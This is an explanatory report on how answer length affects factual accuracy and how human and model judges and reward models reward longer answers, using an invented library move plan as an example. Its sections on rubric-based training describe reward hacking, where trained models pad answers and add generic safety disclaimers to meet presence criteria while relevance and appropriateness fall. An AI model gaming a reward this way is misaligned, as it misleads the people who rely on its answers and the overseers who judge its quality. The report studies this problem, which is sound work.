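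This is good evidence that the amount a model has to write on one topic matters more than the total length. It suggests that a long plan covering crates, staff, shelving and insurance is at less risk of errors than an equally long plan about shelving alone. But the researchers could observe only GPT-4o's behavior, not its knowledge. Some of the fall in accuracy might also come from the checker, because longer texts probably contain more obscure facts, and evidence for those is harder to find even when they are true.

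There are other reasons not to apply the figures directly to the library plans. GPT-4o is an old model, and its longest texts were only a fifth as long as Plan B. It wrote from memory, while a model that searches the web can look up more facts when it runs out of ones it knows. Being told to fill 500 words is also different from choosing to write 500 because there is that much to say. Even so, a fivefold increase in length lowered precision by only 4 points, so length is unlikely to explain the whole 10-point gap between Plans A and B.

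### Errors per claim and errors per document

A longer document can be more likely to contain an error even when each of its claims is more reliable. Suppose every claim has an independent 2% chance of being wrong. A plan with 40 claims has a 55% chance of containing at least one error. If a better model halves the error rate to 1% but makes 100 claims, the chance rises to 63%.

The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, on conversations users had flagged for factual errors by earlier models, individual claims from GPT-5.5 were 23% more likely to be correct than those from GPT-5.4. However, its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because GPT-5.5 made more claims in each one. Conversations selected for past errors don't represent ordinary use.

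The error rate per claim is the right measure if the director looks up single facts in the plan. The total number of errors and the harm each one could cause matter more if staff will follow the whole plan without checking it.

### Asking models to be brief

If longer answers contain more errors, asking for shorter ones might make models more accurate. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports a large effect, but only on a narrow set of questions. Hakim ran 31 models on 1,485 problems and found 115 on which small models did better than large ones. Seven of the 31 then answered those 115 problems again under instructions to be brief, with limits such as 50 words for maths and 10 for reading questions.

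With short answers, the four large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the three small models lost about 3 points from 84.4%. The large models' median response fell from 197 tokens to 78. On the maths problems, the small models had led by 13 points, but with short answers the large models led by 8. Hakim concludes that the large models had reasoned at too much length and made errors along the way.

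The experiment probably overstates how much brevity helps, because Hakim chose problems that large models had done badly on. When most answers are wrong, almost any change to the prompt is likely to correct more answers than it makes wrong. Testing the remaining 1,370 problems would have been a useful check, since short answers might have lowered accuracy there. Hakim also notes that the large models were selected partly because they showed the problem strongly.

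The tasks also differ from writing plans or reports. They were school-level maths, yes-or-no questions about a passage, and questions on science and common sense, each with one correct answer. The models mostly cut intermediate steps. The passage questions are the closest to document work because they require a model to connect several sentences. On those questions, brevity did not narrow the gap between large and small models. When models could give only the final answer, accuracy fell for both large and small models, so some of the intermediate steps were useful.

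Other evidence suggests that an answer's length is a poor guide to its accuracy. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reports how 34 models answered 169 multiple-choice radiology questions. Correct responses had a median length of 280 tokens, and incorrect ones 256. When every model also received a report with relevant medical evidence, the medians were 660 for correct responses and 668 for incorrect ones. These questions too have one right answer, so the results don't show how length relates to accuracy in long documents.

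### When better models write longer answers

Legal research is much closer to the reports compared here. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 413 questions written by practising US attorneys. One question was whether a haulage company can stop paying for leased trailers whose refrigeration has failed. The models could search the web and a database of court decisions before answering. An answer counted as correct only if it met every criterion in the attorneys' rubric and its citations proved valid.

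Models that wrote longer answers tended to get more questions right. The Spearman rank correlation between average length and accuracy was about 0.7, but with only 13 models, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the shortest answers, at about 350 words, and had the lowest accuracy, 12.6%.

This doesn't make length the cause, since two models near the top had similar accuracy with answers of very different lengths. GPT-5.5 came second with 40.0% correct and averaged about 990 words, among the shortest answers in the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came third with 38.5% and averaged about 2,320 words, the longest. GPT-5.5 got 50 questions right that Sonnet missed, and Sonnet got 44 right that GPT-5.5 missed, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

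The attorneys' own reference answers averaged 536 words. Drozdov and colleagues read the models' answers to the five public questions and found that most of the extra length came from headings, background and explanations of undisputed points. They think length correlates with accuracy because more capable models happen to write more.

The grading may also contribute. A longer answer has more chances to meet each criterion, and an additional false statement usually doesn't lower the score unless it contradicts a criterion or comes with an invalid citation. The benchmark's accuracy is therefore partly a measure of completeness. Its results can be consistent with those of Zhao, Liu and colleagues, because an additional paragraph can lower a document's factual precision while meeting another criterion in the rubric.

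A comparison between models can't tell the director what would happen if one of them wrote more. For that, each model has to write at more than one length. Suppose the director asks both models for plans of 1,000 and 2,500 words and gets these results for factual precision (the figures are invented):

| | 1,000 words | 2,500 words |
|---|---|---|
| Model that wrote Plan A | 90% | 86% |
| Model that wrote Plan B | 84% | 80% |

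Each model is 4 points less accurate when it writes the longer plan, and Plan A's model is 6 points more accurate than the other at either length. So length accounts for 4 points of the 10-point gap between the original plans, and the difference between the models accounts for the other 6. If Plan A's model had normally written 2,500 words and the other model 1,000, the director would have compared 86% with 84%. The longer plan would have looked more accurate, even though writing more made both models less accurate.

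### What accuracy means for a plan

Claim-level checking covers only part of a plan. Zhao, Liu and colleagues' checker treats every statement as verifiable, so it could count "Move the children's section first" as an error for lack of evidence. VeriScore should exclude such instructions. Drozdov and colleagues used only questions with objective answers, which excluded strategy, negotiation and drafting choices with no single right answer. An evaluator has to assess a plan's proposals in other ways, starting with the facts behind them.

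A proposal can depend on a premise that the plan states as fact, such as "The new building's lift carries two tonnes." If the premise is wrong, an otherwise sensible proposal may fail. Many premises in a library plan are local, and a web search won't find the lift's certificate or the contract with the builders. An automatic checker that relies on the web would count such premises as unsupported even when they are true. The director should give the checker the library's own documents or have a staff member check these claims.

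Some premises are forecasts. Nobody can yet verify that the builders will finish by 1 July, so it makes more sense to ask whether the plan presents the date as an assumption and whether the date is reasonable given the contract.

Whether a plan is feasible often depends on arithmetic. At 40 books to a crate, 80,000 books fill 2,000 crates. If two crews can each move 100 crates a day, the move takes ten working days. A plan that allows five days is not feasible, even if its figures for the books, crates and crews are all correct. Someone checking each claim separately could miss the problem, because the mistake is in how the plan combines the figures.

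The plan's numbers also have to agree with one another. Suppose it puts the whole collection on 2,000 metres of shelving at 30 books per metre. That is enough for 60,000 books, so if the plan says the collection is larger, at least one of the figures is wrong. A reader can find the error without outside evidence, although correcting it might require measuring the shelves.

Longer plans usually contain more numbers that could conflict, but they can also be easier to check. If a short plan only gives "two weeks" for moving the books, the director can't tell whether that is realistic. A longer plan that gives the number of crates and the speed of the crews may contain a mistake, but the director can find it and correct the schedule before the movers arrive. When comparing the accuracy of two plans, the director should therefore also note which important estimates have no supporting figures.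 Otherwise a plan could appear more accurate only because it leaves out the numbers that would show it was wrong.

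## Why people and model judges prefer longer answers

People often prefer longer answers because those answers contain more that they can use. A reader who prefers Plan B to Plan A, for example, may be right, because Plan B meets four more of the director's criteria and contains 44 more correct claims. Explaining a fallback date or the terms of an insurance policy takes space.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, had GPT-4 answer 805 everyday requests normally, briefly and in detail. Then 25 people who work in technology and know language models well compared the brief and detailed answers with the normal ones. They preferred the detailed answer to the normal one 62% of the time, but preferred the brief answer only 11% of the time. The brief answers probably left out things that readers wanted. The experiment doesn't show whether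 the same people would also prefer a longer answer that added nothing new.

### Telling length bias from a preference for content

A preference for longer (or shorter) text counts as length bias only if it remains when the content is equal. Evaluators can check for this bias with two tests. In a padding test, the judge compares an answer with a longer version that adds words but no new content. In a truncation test, the judge compares a complete answer with a version that stops early, so the longer text is better.

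For a padding test, the library's director could have a model stretch Plan A from 1,000 words to 1,500 by introducing and restating every step. For a truncation test, the director could cut Plan B off after 1,000 words, which would remove the last steps of the move.

| What the judge responds to | Padding test | Truncation test |
|---|---|---|
| Content | No preference, or prefers the original | Prefers the complete version |
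| Length | Prefers the padded version | Prefers the complete version |
| Brevity | Prefers the original | Prefers the cut version |

Testing a judge on only truncation or only padding is not enough. A judge that always picks the longer text gets a perfect score for truncation, and one that always picks the shorter text seems to recognize padding.

The result of a padding test is usually a single score:

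length bias = share of pairs where the judge prefers the longer text − share where it prefers the shorter

The length bias score runs from −1 to +1. If a judge prefers the longer text in 30 of 50 pairs and the shorter in 10, and rates the other 10 as ties, its score is 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4. A score of 0 is neutral only if padding does no harm. The library's staff would have to read the extra 500 words, so a judge that rated every pair a tie would arguably still be too lenient on padding.

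It is also hard to pad an answer without adding any content. A model that elaborates may add an example or a reason that some readers find useful, so a preference for that version isn't entirely a bias.

### How people respond to longer answers

People may prefer longer answers partly because a longer explanation makes an answer seem more reliable. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They showed people a question with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct.

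Of the 301 participants, 179 took part in the experiment on length. Each saw 40 questions, either multiple-choice questions on academic subjects or trivia. The researchers fixed the model's answer before it wrote explanations of different lengths, so the additional words could not make the answer more accurate. The median long explanation had between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, and the median short one had between 24 and 34. A third version gave no reasons and had about nine words, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

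Participants were most confident in an answer when its explanation was long, less confident when it was short, and least confident when there was none. The Bayes factor for long against short explanations was 25, which means the results were 25 times more likely if length affected confidence than if it didn't. This is strong evidence of an effect, but it doesn't measure its size.

The researchers also checked whether longer explanations helped people recognise wrong answers. They calculated the chance that a participant would rate a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% with guessing. The chance was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, so the explanations did not help. The models' internal probabilities did much better, at 75% to 78%. The explanations therefore did not convey useful information that the models had about which answers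 were likely to be wrong.

Most participants lacked the expertise to check what they read, and the researchers asked those with trivia questions not to look up the answers. The director is in a similar position when reading a long explanation of why the new floors can carry the shelving. It may be convincing, but only an engineer would know whether it is right. The study used older models and explanations of about 100 words, and participants rated single answers instead of choosing between documents. It supports one explanation of length bias but can't measure how strong the bias is in people who read reports.

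In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) had crowd workers, experts, GPT-4 and an early version of Claude compare answers with deliberate flaws, including factual errors, bad grammar and excessive brevity. Overall, the judges rated answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

The 2023 version of *Style Over Substance* compares answers using Elo ratings. In GPT-4's comparisons, answers with several minor factual errors scored 1206, while correct but short answers scored 1096. This 110-point gap means GPT-4 would be expected to choose the answer with errors about 65% of the time. It sometimes preferred answers with major errors even when it had noticed them. Among the judges, GPT-4 had the strongest preference for length and the experts had the weakest.

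A short answer may leave out something useful, so this is not a clean test of length bias, but it does show that judges can give completeness too much weight compared with accuracy. Wu and Aji suggested rating each aspect of an answer separately, which improved the models' judgements, especially of factual accuracy. It made no significant difference to the judgements of the crowd workers, who had given similar ratings to answers with more and less serious errors. They had probably not checked the facts, so they would not have known which claims to mark down when scoring accuracy separately.

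### The cost of checking a long document

Suppose the director's fact-checker needs three minutes for each claim. Plan A's 40 claims take two hours and Plan B's 100 take five. With two hours for each plan, the fact-checker would finish Plan A but leave 60 claims in Plan B unchecked. If Plan B's errors are spread evenly, about 12 of those 60 claims are wrong. A reader who accepts every unchecked claim therefore takes much more of the longer plan on trust, even without consciously preferring length.

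Experts had the weakest preference for length in Wu and Aji's study, perhaps because they can reject some false claims from memory. But reading long reports closely takes experts a long time too. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, June 2026) brings together expert judgements from several projects. In one, eight graduate students with backgrounds in medicine or biology each compared 90 pairs of medical reviews, which averaged about 4,800 tokens. They earned roughly 100 yuan an hour and the total cost was about 58,000 yuan, which pays for around 580 hours, or at most about 48 minutes per comparison.

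Chen and colleagues also commissioned new scores for 640 research reports, which averaged about 10,000 tokens. Two people with relevant backgrounds scored each report, and a third stepped in when they disagreed strongly. The scoring cost about $2,260, or at most $1.77 per score. For that price, the annotators assessed logical structure, presentation and bias but did not try to verify every fact, so even expert ratings of a long report can leave many of its claims unchecked.

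In another project, three experts scored 200 Chinese research reports for comprehensiveness, insight, readability and how well each followed the request, with 68% agreement.

None of these projects gave experts a padded and an unpadded version of the same report, so the ratings don't show whether experts have a length bias when they read long documents. Someone could easily test this by adding 500 words of repetition to half the copies of a report and comparing the scores.

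### Desirability and information mass

A model judge reads a whole document in seconds, but it usually can't look up the claims. Hu and colleagues tried to explain why such judges prefer longer answers by dividing an answer's quality into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Desirability is how likely the judge is to accept the answer for reasons unrelated to its length, such as whether it is correct, consistent and polite. Information mass is how much information the answer contains. The researchers estimate it with conditional entropy, which roughly measures how unpredictable the answer is given the request. Pasting the same plan three times into one file triples the length but leaves the information mass unchanged.

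In the first experiment, Hu and colleagues changed the desirability of GPT-4's answers while keeping their information mass roughly constant. They asked for answers that were biased, contradictory, illogical, offensive or full of unrelated detail. GPT-4 also judged each one against the normal answer to the same request. All five kinds won well under half of their comparisons, as did normal answers tripled in length by repetition. Answers written to be especially logical or relevant won more than half.

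The second experiment varied the information mass, using the same brief and detailed answers that the 25 people judged. GPT-4 chose the detailed version 66% of the time, only slightly more often than the people did (62%). It also chose the brief version a little more often (16%, compared with 11%).

The researchers also had GPT-4 answer the requests within five length ranges. The judge compared these answers with the originals, which averaged 364 words.

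| Requested length | Average words | Win rate against the original answers |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 200 words | 146 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 words | 355 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 words | 541 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 words | 708 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 words | 913 | 67.0% |

The win rate rises up to about 700 words and then drops slightly. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers become less consistent, which lowers their desirability. Their account can explain why more words help only up to a point, while a simple preference for length cannot.

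However, the formula doesn't show that GPT-4's preference was justified. Information mass includes false and irrelevant information, so an invented delivery date adds to it just as a real one does. The invented date should lower desirability, but only if the judge notices that it is wrong. In one of the paper's examples, where the task was only to decide whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 preferred a long, redundant answer, while people preferred a shorter one.

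The two parts are also difficult to separate. A model asked for a detailed answer may also organise it better, and the better organisation would itself improve the win rate. GPT-4 both wrote and judged the answers in the main experiments, although the same patterns appeared with answers from other models.

On this account, a judge comparing the library plans might prefer Plan B for its additional content. The judge could still be rewarding padding, because 500 words of plausible elaboration are much harder to recognise as padding than three identical copies of an answer.

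### Two audits with different answers

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, April 2026) reports padding and truncation tests of five model judges. For the padding test, Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded 50 short answers from an average of 64 words to 178, adding elaboration but no new facts. For the truncation test, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers from an average of 485 words to 182, always at the end of a sentence.

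The judges first received a simple prompt asking for a verdict and a reason. In another version, they reasoned step by step, scored five criteria (including completeness and depth of reasoning) and saw each pair in both orders.

| Judge | Length bias, simple prompt | Length bias, detailed prompt | Preferred the complete answer, simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 88% |
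| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 100% |

Llama and the two Gemini models favoured the longer text with both prompts. With the simple prompt, GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the shorter text by a margin of only six pairs out of 50, which could be chance. With the detailed prompt, Claude favoured the longer text. Soumik suggests that the detailed prompt may lead judges to see the longer answer as more thorough. Length bias depends on the instructions as well as the model, so a test result applies only to the prompt used.

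All five judges usually recognised that the truncated answers were worse. This was an easy test, since an answer that loses 60% of its text probably lacks an ending, which a judge could notice without assessing the content.

Judges may also prefer a long report partly for its layout, because longer documents tend to have more headings and lists. When Soumik gave the judges the same content in Markdown and in plain prose, Claude and the two Gemini models favoured Markdown by 0.68 to 0.76 on the same kind of scale, a much stronger preference than they showed for longer text. Two people who compared 30 of these pairs chose Markdown 57% of the time.

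An audit published in June 2026, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), seems to contradict the padding results. Norman, Rivera and Hughes tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 2,391 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with human verdicts. The correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for every judge.

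The audit includes all five of Soumik's judges. Llama, which had the strongest length bias in the padding test, has a correlation of 0.0011 between length and verdict, while Claude Sonnet 4's is 0.0035. The difference between them is too small to be meaningful, because chance alone typically moves a correlation by about 0.02 in a sample of 2,391 pairs. It is unclear why Llama strongly favours longer answers in the padding test but shows almost no link between length and verdict in the audit.

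The two studies measure different things, because a padding test holds content constant, while MT-Bench contains ordinary answers that differ in content, accuracy and length. Suppose a judge compares four pairs of notices to library staff, and one notice in each pair is 200 words longer. In two pairs the extra words are padding, and the judge picks the longer notice. In the other two the longer notice gives the wrong date, and the judge picks the shorter one. The judge's choices are then uncorrelated with length, even though the judge picked the padded notice both times the content was equal.

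A judge with no length bias could also have a high correlation if the longer answers in the sample were usually better. The correlation for human verdicts on the same pairs would help show whether 0.01 is a fair result or a sign that judges give too little credit to thorough answers.

Norman and colleagues warn against treating the problem as solved. They used a single prompt for all comparisons and turned off or limited reasoning in models that normally reason before answering. Their audit is good evidence that length hardly predicts verdicts in ordinary comparisons of short chat answers. Soumik's test fits the definition of length bias more closely, but it has only 50 pairs, and its judges date from 2024 and 2025. Anyone planning to use a newer judge would have to run a padding test to find out whether it rewards filler.

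### Judging long reports

Both audits used short answers. According to Chen and colleagues, the answers in MT-Bench average 194 tokens. Plan A would have about 1,300 tokens and Plan B about 3,250. The documents in LongJudgeBench, Chen and colleagues' benchmark, average 9,250 tokens.

Padding is harder to spot in a long report than in a few lines of text, because the same point may appear in sections that are pages apart and the judge has to decide whether the second mention adds anything. Fan and colleagues found that judges who read whole reports often miss repetition. A judge that ignores padding in a chat answer might therefore reward it in a report. Chen and colleagues measured how often judges agree with experts on long documents, but didn't test padding.

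LongJudgeBench covers research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing, medical reviews and long worked answers to questions with a known solution. The researchers tested seven models, one of them with and without reasoning, and gave them different combinations of rubrics and reference material. Average accuracy was 56%, compared with about 50% for choosing between two documents at random. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with reference material, reached 67%.

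Model judges made some errors by rewarding broad coverage even when the answer wasn't useful. One user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The response had about 12,000 tokens on software commands and general background, but only a few sentences on the orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87. In another case, the same judge gave 8.85 to a 14,000-token report that confused two technologies with similar names, while the human score was 5.37.

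The researchers chose these cases to illustrate failures, so they don't show how common such errors are. They also don't prove length bias, since nobody tested whether a shorter version would have scored lower. But the first case shows how a judge can reward a long report for material that the reader didn't need.

#### Order effects

A judge may also prefer whichever document comes first, or whichever comes second. To test for this, Chen and colleagues reversed the order of each pair of creative texts and each pair of medical reviews. The table shows how often six of the judges, working without rubrics or references, picked the same position both times and so contradicted themselves.

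| Judge | Creative writing | Medical reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 78.7% | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.0% | 38.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% | 33.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6% | 23.3% |

If GPT-5.2 preferred Plan B when Plan B came second, the director would have learned little, because the judge might prefer Plan A in that position too. Order effects can also be mistaken for length bias. If an evaluator always puts the longer plan first, a judge that favours the first document will seem to favour longer plans.

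These rates are much higher than those for short answers. In Norman and colleagues' audit, GPT-4o mini changed its verdict on 12.7% of MT-Bench pairs when the order changed, and on 38% of pairs from a harder benchmark of short answers. The audit used a broader count, which included changes to or from a tie. Length may not be the only reason for the difference, because creative writing is largely a matter of taste, and a judge with no clear preference between two stories may choose based on their order.

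#### Context overflow

Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take in at once. In one LongJudgeBench task, the judge ranks four surveys of the same scientific topic, which together average about 115,000 tokens before the researchers add a rubric or reference material. Some prompts exceeded the judge's context window, so it returned no valid verdict. Other judgements failed because the model refused to assess material about criminal law. Chen and colleagues count both kinds of failure as errors, so a low score can mean that a judge could not process the documents rather than that it judged them badly.

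Plans A and B total about 4,550 tokens, which fits easily into a current model's context window. Several long reports could overflow it if a judge has to rank them together, and shortening them to fit may remove the content that made one of them better.

#### Accuracy on longer documents

Judges are less accurate on longer documents for some kinds of writing but not others. Chen and colleagues divided each dataset into four groups by length. Four of the stronger judges were generally less accurate on the longer scientific surveys and worked answers, and on the longer documents among the 640 research reports that the researchers had commissioned scores for. On the 200 Chinese research reports, accuracy was higher in the second-shortest group than in the shortest or the longest. Accuracy did not fall with length for creative writing and followed no clear pattern for medical reviews.

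With a rubric, the judges' average accuracy rose from 55% to 71% on the Chinese reports but fell on the medical reviews. The medical comparisons asked which report had more insight, and a list of criteria may not help a judge that lacks the medical knowledge to apply it.

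## How training makes answers longer

Developers also train models on preferences like these. A grader's slight preference for longer answers decides few comparisons, but training applies it across thousands of answers, which can give the model a strong tendency to write long ones.

### From a preference to a habit

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people or model judges first compare pairs of answers to the same request. A separate model, the reward model, then learns to predict their choices by giving every answer a score. Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

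P(first answer preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores. Next, the model in training writes several answers to each request, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The cycle then starts again with new answers.

Suppose graders choose a detailed plan over a brief one 62% of the time, as people did with everyday requests in Hu and colleagues' experiment. By the formula, that is a score gap of 0.49. Training usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the original model. The best trade-off between reward and penalty is

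new odds = old odds × e^(score gap ÷ β)

If the original model wrote detailed and brief plans equally often and β is 0.1, the odds of a detailed plan rise from 1:1 to about 134:1. The model would then write detailed plans more than 99% of the time, although graders preferred them only 62% of the time. With a β of 0.5, it would write them 73% of the time. Real training may stop well short of this optimum, but it still makes detailed plans more common.

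Rewarding detailed plans does no harm if they are better for nearly every request. But longer answers often have more content, so a reward model can learn to use length as a clue to which answer graders preferred. It will then give high scores to padding too.

### Length effects in reward models

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal and colleagues studied RLHF in three settings and found that most of the increase in reward came from longer answers. When they rewarded length alone, they reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF. They traced this effect mainly to the reward models, which had learned a length bias from the preference data.

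Newer reward models can have the opposite bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models on school-level maths problems in *One Bias After Another* (March 2026). For each problem they had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a padded version of the correct answer. The correct answers averaged 171 words before padding and 477 after. A reward model without length bias should score the correct answer above the wrong one just as often when the correct answer is padded.

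None of the five passed. The oldest, based on a model called DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the answers were similar in length, but usually chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models were less likely to choose the correct answer when it was padded, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer. Their developers had selected the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, and seem to have overcorrected.

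A reward model that penalises padding can still give longer answers higher scores in ordinary use. On a varied set of answers, the correlation between length and reward was 0.61 for the DeBERTa model and 0.27 for Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models that had overcorrected. The longer answers in that set may have been better. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to the same request, the average absolute correlation was only 0.10. They didn't use these reward models to train a language model, so their results don't show how much a given bias would change the length of its answers.

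### When the reward is a rubric

Developers can also replace the reward model with a rubric of weighted criteria and a model judge. The judge checks the answer against each criterion, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns.

If the library director's 20 criteria had equal weights, each would be worth 5 points out of 100. Most would probably be presence criteria, which a plan meets by including something, such as a fallback date. An absence criterion requires the plan to avoid something, such as errors or unnecessary text. Suppose one of the 20 was the absence criterion "contains nothing unnecessary". A model that added 800 rambling words to meet four more presence criteria would gain 20 points for those and lose only the 5 points for the absence criterion.

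Real rubrics can be even more one-sided. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) sorted 12,956 criteria for 500 medical requests and found that presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%. It is much easier to list what a good answer contains than every way it could go wrong.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with rubrics like these. The average length of its answers to medical questions grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. The weighted share of presence criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Among answers to the same request at different points in training, length had a correlation of 0.53 with the share of presence criteria met and almost exactly zero with the share of absence criteria met.

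The largest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor. The model met 25.6% of these criteria before training and 60.4% afterwards. Such a disclaimer fits almost any medical answer, whether or not the rest has improved.

Length also depended on which judge supplied the reward. Medical answers grew to 2.8 times their original length with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, and to 4.1 times with GPT-4o mini, which is less accurate. GPT-4o mini more often gave credit for criteria that an answer only partly met or touched on. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only once with each judge, so chance could explain some of the difference.

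### More claims and more errors

To find out whether the answers had improved, the researchers asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to compare the original and trained models, using the GPT-OSS-120B run. With the rubric, these judges preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of requests. Without it, they preferred the original model's answers for 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

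| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rating for factual correctness depends on the number of errors in an answer. An answer with one or two minor errors gets a 5, and one with three or four errors gets a 3. A longer answer can therefore get a lower rating even if its claims are just as reliable.

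Answers that met more presence criteria tended to make more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect hardly changed (−0.01). Much of the increase in incorrect claims therefore probably came from answers making more claims overall. A patient who acts on the whole answer is still exposed to more errors.

The judges were told to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer, so some preference for the shorter answers was to be expected. Their preference for the original model is therefore not a neutral judgment of length.

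Mahmoud and colleagues warn that their evidence is correlational. They suggest changing the rubric's weights or adding more absence criteria, but did not retrain the model with either change. Their results are consistent with the idea that one-sided rubrics make answers longer, but do not prove it.

### Is length what makes the answers worse?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) reports a similar reversal but attributes it to how the reward combines criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed rubrics written for each request. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians wrote and the training didn't use, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the answers on both.

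After training with the usual weighted sum, coverage rose but appropriateness fell by more than half. When one user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with 10,890 characters. The reply failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that a verbose answer should not make the referral hard to find.

The researchers then halved the maximum answer length during training. Answers became 42% shorter, but appropriateness barely improved. Changing how the criteria were combined, without changing their wording, helped more.

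| Training reward | Average characters | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3,000 | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 11,700 | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the maximum length | 6,800 | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 10,400 | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups (ProRubric) | 9,800 | 36.8 | 35.0 |

In the grouped version, an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Suppose four of the library criteria require the plan to give the new floor's load limit, the shelf dimensions, a floor plan and the building manager's name. Under a weighted sum, a plan without the load limit still gets three quarters of these points. In a group it gets none, so the model can't make up for the missing limit by adding easier details. ProRubric, the paper's own method, also rewrites each group as a short description and adds a condition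 that makes the whole group fail.

The researchers also tested which changes to an answer raised the reward before any training. They edited the original model's answers to 300 medical cases and scored them again. Naming one more relevant item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. That loss was no larger than the effect of rewording an answer without changing its meaning, which moved the reward by about 1 point. With grouped criteria, naming an extra item no longer raised the reward.

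Grouping recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness while answers stayed more than three times their original length, which is good evidence that the weighted sum caused some of the loss.

The test doesn't show that length is harmless, because even the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the original model's, and brevity might have helped most below that length. In another version of the weighted-sum run, a strong penalty for moving away from the original model kept answers to 4,100 characters. Appropriateness was 49.3, close to where it started. The researchers attribute this to the model having almost stopped learning, and coverage was only 28.4. But ProRubric with a weaker penalty averaged 4,900 characters and scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, so a model could still learn something while giving much shorter answers. The penalty restrains all of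 the model's behaviour, so these runs can't isolate the effect of length.

All versions in the table with a rubric reward also lost reward for answers above 4,096 tokens. At roughly four characters per token, an answer of 11,700 characters has about 2,900 tokens, so the penalty probably never applied to the typical answer. To discourage ordinary padding, a length penalty has to start near the length readers want.

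Whether longer answers were worse depended on the field. On a separate measure of appropriateness, the weighted sum lowered scores in medicine, science and dialogue but raised them by 16 points in writing. The trained model's science answers were more complete but less focused than the original model's. In blind comparisons, DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly always chose the trained model's science answers, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the original model's in about 90% of the pairs it decided. Someone who wants a broad research report might prefer the trained model's answers, while someone who wants a quick answer might prefer the original's.

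### Training that made answers shorter

Training with rubrics doesn't always produce longer answers. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained another small Qwen3 model to follow detailed instructions. Its answers to 81 validation requests became 33% shorter, falling from 1,097 tokens to 733, while its average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795. Those figures come from the best of ten checkpoints. Length showed no trend across the 50 training batches, so the result is better evidence that answers need not grow than that this reward shortens them.

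*Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger drop. It replaced rubrics written for each request with 29 reusable criteria and selected the relevant ones each time. Final answers averaged 364 tokens, compared with 683 for the original model.

| Study | Task | Criteria per request | Length before | Length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Medical questions | About 26 | 2,086 characters | 5,778 characters |
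| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Medical questions | 27–32 | 3,000 characters | 11,700 characters |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | Following instructions | About 7 | 1,097 tokens | 733 tokens |
| Yang and colleagues | Working with health data | About 12 | 683 tokens | 364 tokens |

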